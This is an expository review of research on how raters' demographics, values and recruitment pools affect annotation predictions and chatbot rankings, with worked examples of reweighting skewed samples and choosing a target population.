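Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested both situations in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, which together contained 147,297 judgements from 2,614 raters about the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each rater's answer. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, ethnicity and education), a code number identifying the rater, or both.

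When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. A rater's code number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the code number gave no substantial gain. When the raters were new, demographics made a negligible difference. The code number didn't help either, as expected, since the new raters' codes were new to the model.

Demographics had helped with familiar raters mostly because the model used them to recognise individuals, rather than to learn how groups judge. Nearly all of the benefit came from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data. If a dataset contains only one Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him as well as a code number would. For raters with common profiles, demographics brought no consistent gain.

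The number of raters limits what this experiment can show about groups. For chatbot safety, the model learned from 86 people and predicted the answers of 25 others. Only six people in that dataset shared the most common profile, so a modest link between background and judgement would have been hard to learn. The sentiment task had 1,036 raters for training and gave the same result, but its raters were all over 50, so an effect of age would have been hard to detect.

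The safety task may also exaggerate the value of knowing who the rater is. The paper describes 104 raters, but the researchers used 86 for training, 12 for choosing the training settings and 25 for testing. That makes 123, the size of the full DICES-350 panel before Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 people for poor work, so the study may have included those 19. If any of them gave every conversation the same label, the model could very easily predict their labels from their code numbers.

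Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues that had different results. In that study, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identity codes made them worse than predictions from the text alone. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) partly explains such conflicting results. In hate-speech data, demographics were most useful when raters agreed about the training texts but disagreed about the test texts, when there was plenty of training data, and when the same kinds of people appeared in the training and test sets. A model that relied on the text and used demographics mainly when the text left it uncertain did well, and most of its gains came on comments that divided raters.

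### Values, personality and past opinions

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested short descriptions of raters' values, which a language model wrote from examples of each person's ratings. These descriptions contained more useful information for predicting the person's other ratings than demographics did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples. However, because the descriptions partly summarise past ratings, the result does not show that asking people about their values in a questionnaire would work as well.

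*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used what people had revealed about themselves online to predict their judgements. The judgements came from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and others say whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers predicted about 212,000 of these verdicts, each from up to five earlier comments by the person who gave it. They compared comments containing different kinds of personal information with comments chosen at random or for their similarity to the conflict.

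| Earlier comments given to the model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Experiences, such as work and hobbies | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Five at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five most similar to the conflict | 71.4% | 62.6 |

Demographics had the highest F1 of the four kinds of personal information, but five random comments did almost as well. The demographic category was also broad, and most of the comments the model used from it were statements of identity, such as being happily married, rather than age or gender. People had written different amounts about each subject, so the ranking of the four categories is not a fair comparison. Comments similar to the quarrel being judged did best of all, probably because many of them gave the person's opinion of a comparable quarrel.

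Even the best model was not very accurate. About 70% of all verdicts cleared the writer, so a program that always gave that verdict would be right about 70% of the time but have an F1 score of only about 41. F1 is therefore more informative than accuracy here.

The evidence on personality is weaker still. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, gave 170 people a ten-item personality test and had them rate one hateful and one neutral post on 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence." They split people at the median on each of five traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, and found that the halves had different patterns of answers. But they did not test whether personality predicts a person's ratings. The only significant age difference in their full model was in how widely answers varied, not in how hateful people found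 the posts on average.

### Telling a language model who the rater is

Some researchers hope to replace a panel of human raters with a language model told to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. This would be cheap, but it would work only if the model can predict how such people judge.

Without any such instruction, language models agree more closely with some groups than with others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human raters in the POPQUORN dataset, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters. On five-point scales, the models' answers were further from Black raters' answers than from White raters', by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. But demographics explained little of the distance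 between the models' answers and those of individual raters.

Schäfer and colleagues also tried placebo instructions, which gave the model irrelevant traits such as a star sign, a favourite colour or a house number. These instructions sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic ones did. The researchers conclude that only the demographic changes were systematic, but the placebo results show that a change in a model's answers does not prove that it has adopted a group's perspective.

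In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether giving a model a demographic profile moves its answers towards those of people who fit the profile. They gave 23 open models the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy tasks from *Beyond Demographics*, with and without a profile, and compared each model's spread of answers with that of the matching human raters.

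Eleven of the models were base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. For these, a profile brought the answers slightly closer to the humans' for every gender, ethnic and education group. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, profiles had almost no effect on average. They brought the answers closer to those of White raters, men, and people with a high school or college education, but moved them further from those of Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

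The largest losses were on offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its answers further from those of Black raters. The change was equivalent to shifting 30% of its answers by one step on the five-point scale, or about 35% for Black women.

For each group, the table shows how far the human raters' average differed from the average of all raters, and how far the profile moved the instruction-trained models' ratings. If the models had reproduced the real differences, the two figures would match.

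| Group | Offensiveness, human difference | Offensiveness, change in models | Politeness, human difference | Politeness, change in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Women in these data found the comments no more offensive than average, but the models predicted that they would. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the models predicted higher politeness ratings for them. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping and suspect that it comes from instruction training, because the base versions of the same models did not show the same pattern of harm. Larger models agreed better with people overall, but a rater's profile helped them no more than it helped smaller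 models.

The human figures are less certain than the table suggests. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between models and tasks, not the chance that another sample of Black or Asian raters would have answered differently. In the POPQUORN reanalysis, none of the differences between ethnic groups in offensiveness ratings remained significant once the statistical model accounted for individual raters. The experiment therefore shows that profiles often moved the models' answers away from those of these particular raters, which is a good reason not to substitute profiles for recruited people, but it doesn't show precisely how far the models were from Black or Asian Americans in general.

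### Small for one person, visible in an average

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that researchers have underestimated the influence of demographics by judging them on how well they predict individual ratings. They treat each rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's background shifts that view, and a personal remainder that background cannot explain. Averaging the ratings of *n* people from the same group divides the variance of the personal remainder by *n* but does not shrink the differences between groups. In the example at the start of this section, individuals vary around their group's average by 1.0 point. Averages of 100 people vary by only 0.1, so the 0.4-point gap between groups is easy to see.

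They tested this on DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE, the dataset with raters from 21 countries. The table shows average results for nine language models that received instructions but no further training. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and a lower squared error is better.

| Target of the prediction | Measure | No demographics | Demographics | Demographics, with reasoning about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
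| One rater's answer | Balanced accuracy | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| A group's average for a text | Mean squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| All raters' average for a text | Mean squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Demographics made almost no difference to individual predictions but clearly improved the averages. This is consistent with the human ratings, where no single characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two raters from the same group agreed about as often as two from different groups, with a difference of at most 3.1 percentage points.

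Part of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge of groups. The largest gain was in predicting the average of all raters, which in principle requires no information about any one of them. Without demographics, the models predicted too much agreement. For 37% of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object, but this was true of only 17% of the texts. Mentioning different kinds of people may simply have led the models to predict more varied opinions. Shuffling profiles among raters, as in the 2023 control, is one way to separate this effect from knowledge about groups.

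When the models reasoned about a rater's background before answering, their predictions partly matched which groups were generally stricter, which is some evidence that the predictions reflected real group differences. They were much worse at predicting which texts a group would find unusually offensive, beating chance by less than four percentage points. The improved averages also do not contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, since an overall gain can include losses for particular groups.

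Wang and colleagues are right that a group difference can matter even when it predicts individuals poorly. Suppose the ratings in the opening example concern a chatbot with a million users in each group, and that anyone who would rate it below 2 stops using it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 21% of the first group and 12% of the second would leave. That is roughly 97,000 more people from the first group, even though knowing a person's group would still be a poor guide to whether they would leave. Similarly, the age differences in HUMAINE could matter to a company choosing a chatbot for millions of people, even if age hardly helps to predict a single vote.

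### Predicting judgements of AI systems

DICES is the main exception to the focus on human-written text, because its raters judged the safety of chatbot replies. Wang and colleagues found that no single characteristic explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES labels for the same conversation, less than in either dataset of human-written comments. This suggests that the weak link between background and individual judgements also holds for chatbot safety. But DICES conversations come from attempts to provoke bad replies, and judging whether a reply is harmful may depend on different things from judging whether it is useful.

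Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied ordinary preferences among chatbot replies. They analysed 1,396 PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 replies from 21 language models, and tested how well information about a person predicted choices that were not used to fit the statistical model. Personal information improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general like.

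Participants' tastes did differ, especially in how much they rewarded length, and these differences were stable. But half of the participants had held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate one person's tastes well. Participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, including in later conversations. Participants' rankings of general qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

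*PRISM-X* tested whether using personal information would make people like a chatbot more. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned for a blind comparison of four models. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and participants liked it almost as much as a personalised model that was also trained on their own ratings. They preferred both to a model that was given a written description of them, and it made little difference whether the description contained only demographics or also summarised their past preferences.

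The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants far less than those participants agreed with themselves.

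## What happens when the raters are unlike the users?

When raters are unlike the people who use a system, researchers may rank the wrong system first. This happens only if the over-represented raters prefer different systems from everyone else. If they just rate every system more generously, the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. Raters are often better educated and more used to AI than the public, and open leaderboards record almost nothing about their voters. Researchers can reweight results to correct for age or education, but not for whatever makes some people volunteer to judge AI.

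### Who joins the pool

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked American Mechanical Turk workers whether a machine could truthfully make remarks such as "that movie made me cry". They analysed 355 completed surveys from 286 people. People aged 30 to 49 gave 68% of these responses but make up 33% of US adults. Those aged 50 or over gave 12%, compared with their 46% share of adults. Graduate or professional degrees were nearly four times as common as in the population (42% compared with 11%). The quality checks may have contributed to this mix, because 53% of all responses failed them.

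The skew probably affected the main result, which was that raters judged 20% to 30% of remarks in some common sources of chatbot training data impossible for a machine to make truthfully. Older raters were less likely to think a machine could truthfully make a remark, and raters with graduate degrees were more likely to. A panel with more older people and fewer people with graduate degrees would probably have given a higher figure.

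Prolific can match a sample to the US population on a few characteristics, but the sample may still differ widely on others. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of whether agreeable chatbots sway people's choices, used 1,510 participants recruited to match US adults in gender, race and age. Gender and race matched closely, but participants were on average five and a half years younger than US adults, and 59% had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of US adults.

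Prolific samples can also contain a much larger share of daily chatbot users than the public does. Half of the 200 participants in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) used a chatbot daily. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 24% did. A younger sample cannot explain the gap, since daily use did not exceed 34% in any age group in Pew's survey, and neither can chance, since a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points.

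A study's advertisement can make its raters even less like the users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited people on Prolific with an advertisement headed "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". The researchers suspect that this attracted people who already knew the technology well, and suggest leaving AI out of the advertisement. Raters can also be unusually familiar with the task. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a voting-advice chatbot on 331 Germans from Prolific. Of these, 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat, a popular voting-advice website, compared with an estimated 37% of eligible voters.

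Recruiting outside crowdwork platforms doesn't necessarily help. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compared 1,768 Germans who had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in 2023 with 800 from a random sample. The advertisement respondents were twice as likely to use ChatGPT regularly. Across the possible answers, the average relative difference between the samples was 37% for ChatGPT use but 15% for attitudes to AI. A pool can therefore contain far too many chatbot users even if its opinions about AI are closer to typical.

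Some responses may come from an AI and represent nobody, though this seems uncommon. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used AI to write responses or choose answers, and 73% said they used no AI. People may be reluctant to admit using it, so in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues asked only 504 of their 2,500 participants directly. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. The researchers concluded that AI-assisted responses are rare.

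### When a skewed pool changes the ranking

Suppose younger raters choose system A over system B in 60% of comparisons, and older raters do so in 38%. If 70% of the raters in a pool are younger, A wins 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 38 = 53.4% of comparisons. In a population split evenly between the two age groups, A would win 49.0%, so B would rank first instead.

The error is the product of two differences:

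> error = (younger share of pool − younger share of population) × (younger preference for A − older preference for A)

Here, the pool's composition differs from the population's by 20 percentage points and the two groups' preferences differ by 22 points, so the error is 20% of 22, or 4.4 points. If older raters also chose A 60% of the time, the error would be zero however skewed the pool was. If they chose it 55% of the time, A would win 58.5% of comparisons in the pool and 57.5% in the population, so the winner would be the same.

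By this reasoning, the two age groups in HUMAINE that ranked chatbots most differently would need more attention than groups that differ only in size. Researchers can use the formula before a study to decide which skews are worth paying to avoid. For example, a pool with twice the population's share of graduates needs no correction for education if graduates and non-graduates have the same preferences.

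Scores on a scale also depend on how lenient the raters are. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants who used AI at least weekly rated their conversations with a chatbot 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. If weekly users made up 80% of a rater pool but 40% of the target population, a gap of that size would make the average score 0.17 standard deviations too high. A company that releases a chatbot once its average score passes a fixed threshold might then release it too early.

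### Who votes on open leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote on them. The site ranks language models by these votes. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of conversations from the site, describes most users as hobbyists and researchers interested in trying the latest models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the voters in much the same way, but as an expectation rather than a measurement.

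In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log identifies each voter only by a code derived from a network address, which several people may share. It doesn't include voters' ages, education levels or histories of chatbot use, so researchers cannot use it to settle how differences between raters and users affect the results, either by comparing voters by these traits or by reweighting them to match a population.

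Chen and colleagues showed how voters changed over time, using only pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same. Voters could not see which models they were judging. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. However, when voters did pick a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

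The change in voters' standards over time resembled a difference in leniency. Their absolute verdicts became harsher, but their comparisons between models held steady. This is reassuring for anyone using the leaderboard only to rank models. However, it does not show that hobbyists rank models as other people would, because hobbyists may have dominated the site throughout.

LMArena, as the site was called for a time, told visitors that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes make the result more reliable by reducing the effect of chance, but they make it more representative only if they come from people who were previously missing. With a million votes from the 70% younger pool in the example, A's share would be 53.4% with a margin of error of 0.1 points, while the figure for the population would still be 49.0%. LMArena also says that rotating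 users helps to reduce bias. Rotation can stop a few people from dominating the vote, but it doesn't change who visits the site.

Other leaderboards attract different people. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar site run by the French government. It had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors need no account, so little is known about them, but schools and universities use the site widely. About 32% of prompts concern science, technology or education. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. If students prefer different models from other users, their arrival could change the ranking even if the models stayed the same. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that the site's users are self-selected and advise treating the ranking as indicative.

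Researchers can correct for what visitors ask even when they don't know who the visitors are. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used Arena votes to measure how much people value different features of an answer, and allowed these tastes to vary with the prompt. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and coding, but disliked it in most requests for practical guidance. A site with too many coding prompts would therefore favour models that use complex language. Caoui weighted the results to match the mix of prompts on ChatGPT. This still assumes that Arena voters judge answers to a cooking question as ChatGPT's users would.

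### Giving each group its share

Post-stratification would correct the skewed pool in the worked example by giving each younger rater a weight of 50/70, or 0.71, and each older rater a weight of 50/30, or 1.67. The weighted result is 49.0%, the same as in the population.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) uses a standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, to measure the loss:

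> effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

With 700 younger and 300 older raters, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 1,190. The effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 1,190, so the weighted result is about as precise as one from 840 unweighted raters. Weighting therefore removes the bias with only a small loss of precision. Before weighting, A's lead over 50% would be 2.2 times its standard error and would look significant. After weighting, A would have 49.0% with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so there would be no clear winner.

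Reweighting a more skewed sample loses much more precision. Matching the age groups in *Robots-Dont-Cry* to the US population would require counting each response from a person aged 50 or over about four times. The 355 surveys would then be only as precise as about 160 unweighted ones, and the roughly 41 from people aged 50 or over would carry nearly half the weight.

Petrova and colleagues apply the weights to the groups' estimated preferences instead of to individual votes. From each chatbot's baseline skill and group adjustments, they calculate:

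> population skill = baseline + (weighted age adjustment + weighted ethnicity adjustment + weighted political adjustment) ÷ √3

An invented chatbot has a baseline of +0.10 and age adjustments of +0.30 for people aged 18 to 34, −0.05 for those aged 35 to 54, and −0.25 for those aged 55 or over. These age bands make up about 29%, 33% and 38% of US adults. The weighted age adjustment is 0.29 × 0.30 − 0.33 × 0.05 − 0.38 × 0.25, or about −0.02. Dividing this by √3 gives a drop of only 0.01 in the chatbot's skill.

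Weighting by age changes little here because the three age bands make up similar shares of the population. Weighting by ethnicity can matter more. The adjustments average zero across ethnic groups, so the baseline gives each group equal weight, but White people are a majority in both the United States and the United Kingdom.

Because the model adds the three adjustments together, Petrova and colleagues need the population share of each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation, but not of each combination, such as older Asian Conservatives, which few sources report. They still need a source other than the census for the political weights, because neither country's census covers party support.

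### What weighting cannot correct

Weighting can leave large differences between samples if the weights omit characteristics that affect people's answers. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares answers from 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option in late 2024 with answers from 1,099 people on Ipsos and similar survey panels. Even with census weights, the samples differed significantly on 82% of questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the survey panel sample.

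The Prolific sample also had more experience with AI. In that sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the other. But neither experience with AI nor age, sex, income or politics reliably accounted for the differences in attitudes between the samples. The study concerns opinions about AI, so comparisons of chatbots may be less affected. Still, it gives reason to doubt that adding a question about chatbot use would make a Prolific sample equivalent to the public.

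The comparison sample is also an imperfect standard. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* estimates that 47% of American adults had used a language model by November 2024. That is between the two samples' figures for conversations with AI, although the questions differed.

Rethink Priorities calculated the estimate from 1,370 people's answers, using multilevel regression with post-stratification. A multilevel model first estimates the answer for each kind of person, defined by characteristics such as age, education and state, and draws on similar people where the sample has few or none. The researchers then weight each estimate by the number of such people in the population. Ordinary weighting cannot estimate opinion in a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. The model's estimates for such groups assume that the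 missing people resemble those it uses in their place.

Weighting by chatbot use also requires population figures for the same question that raters answered. Such figures now exist for the United States, where Pew's survey gives use by age and Epoch AI began a monthly poll in October 2026. Researchers must copy the survey's wording. Epoch AI changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and shortened the scale for days of use between its July and October polls, and it warns that such changes may affect the answers. No poll can supply the right weights for a questionnaire that asks only how "familiar" raters are with AI. A study like PRISM, which recruited separately in 33 countries, would need figures for each country.

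Volunteers may also differ from other people of the same age and education. Pew's survey found that 23% of Americans aged 65 or over use chatbots. If most raters of that age on a crowdwork platform use chatbots, giving those raters more weight increases the influence of a group that is unusual for its age.

Weighting can then make the error larger. Suppose older raters in the pool choose A 38% of the time, as before, but older people in general would choose it 62% of the time. The true figure for the evenly split population is 61%. The unweighted result, 53.4%, is too low, but the weighted result, 49.0%, is even lower and wrongly puts A behind.

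Better recruitment reduces this risk. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023) distinguishes online opt-in samples from probability-based panels, which recruit people by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. These panels can invite people who would never have looked for a survey. Those people can still decline, so researchers know the chance of selecting each address but not the chance that the person living there will join.

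### Changing the panel in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* shows how a ranking of models, and its effects on people, change when researchers choose different raters. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and rated 21 language models. The sample includes groups matched to the UK and US populations in age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. In other countries, the researchers set quotas to recruit similar numbers from each world region. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

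In their second case study, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people prefer different models. They used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of ordinary, values-based and controversial conversations. This balance prevented a group from favouring a model just because its members had held more conversations of one type. They then converted the ratings into wins and losses between models and used these to rank the models.

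The models' ranking changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

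Some of these moves may be due to chance. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the scores were too noisy to separate the ten best models clearly, and each region has only some of the 1,246 participants. Some of the regional differences may also come from the subjects participants chose within each type of conversation.

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena votes. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Arena, and open models such as Zephyr 7B ranked higher. Differences between the participants may have contributed, but Arena also had more coding and practical tasks, and its voters were not paid. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in rankings comes from the raters.

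In the third case study, the researchers examined who benefits when a small panel chooses one model for everyone. For each country, they repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the matched sample. They also drew panels of 100 consisting only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then measured how well that model suited the whole sample and groups within it, using its average rating and how often people rated it highest among the models they saw.

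Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the US sample, panels of men also tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed panels of the same size did. Panels of White people tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than mixed panels' choices did, but suited people who were not White less well. One possible reason is that White participants were the majority and their tastes were more alike, so 100 of them gave a less noisy estimate of what the majority liked.

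An average can therefore improve while a minority becomes worse off. A company that looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panel. The exact size of the benefit from larger panels is less certain, because the researchers drew the panels from the same national samples they used to measure the outcomes. A panel of 100 is about a third of a sample of roughly 300, so its members' own ratings helped make its choice look good.

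Whichever model was chosen, many people preferred another. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of receiving a person's highest rating when it appeared with up to three others.

### Choosing the target population

All of these corrections require a target population, and the choice of target can determine which system wins. Suppose the younger raters in the worked example are people under 50, who make up about 54% of US adults. According to Pew Research Center, 63% of people under 50 use chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults, so they make up about 70% of chatbot users. The table applies the preferences from the example, 60% among younger people and 38% among older ones, to three possible targets.

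| Target population in the United States | Share under 50 | Comparisons won by A |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | About 54% | About 50% |
| Adults who use chatbots | About 70% | About 53% |
| Adults who use chatbots daily | About 74% | About 54% |

The pool in which 70% of raters are younger matches the age mix of current chatbot users, so reweighting it to match all adults would introduce an error for a company that wants to please those users. The table is based on the assumption that users and non-users of the same age have the same preferences, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

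A company improving an existing product would naturally want ratings from its current users, but they can be hard to sample. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, recruited participants through Reddit and professional networks because no complete list of such users exists. A random survey of the public finds few users of a less popular service. In a March 2026 poll of 2,021 US adults by Ipsos (2026), 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week but only 3%, or about 60 people, had used Claude. A company can draw a random sample from its own customers, which outside researchers usually cannot do.

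Prolific lets researchers recruit by chatbot use, but they must decide who counts as a user. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used Prolific's question about AI use to find ChatGPT users, then excluded anyone who had used it for less than a month or who used it three times or fewer in a typical month. That rule suited a study of chat histories, but in an evaluation of chatbot quality it would remove the newcomers who might find the product hardest to use.

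Researchers also have to decide whether to count people or conversations. If a daily user has thirty conversations a month and an occasional user has one, counting people gives them equal weight, while counting conversations gives the daily user thirty times as much. Counting conversations measures how often the product satisfies someone, but counting people is better for estimating how many customers might leave.

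Likely users are a better target for a new product, or for one whose audience is changing. In Pew's surveys, chatbot use among Americans aged 65 or over rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026, although the question's wording changed. A company that tuned its chatbot to the users of 2024 would have given little weight to many people who started using one later. Forecasts of who will join are uncertain, so it helps to report results by age group and let readers apply their own weights.

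The case for sampling everyone affected is strongest for safety. A person who never uses a chatbot may still receive a message written by one or be the subject of an insult it produces. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI by early 2026, so a panel of users would exclude more than four fifths of that population. Non-users are less suited to judging whether a coding assistant saves time, since they don't do the work it is meant to help with. An AI developer could reasonably ask programmers about usefulness and a much broader group about harm.

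When raters are judging harm, weighting by population can hide the view of a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 80% of its members find a reply abusive, while 5% of everyone else does, the weighted average is under 6%. A rule based on that average would probably approve the reply. To protect the smaller group, a developer would need to recruit enough of its members to estimate their view separately, and limit the share of each group that can find a reply abusive.
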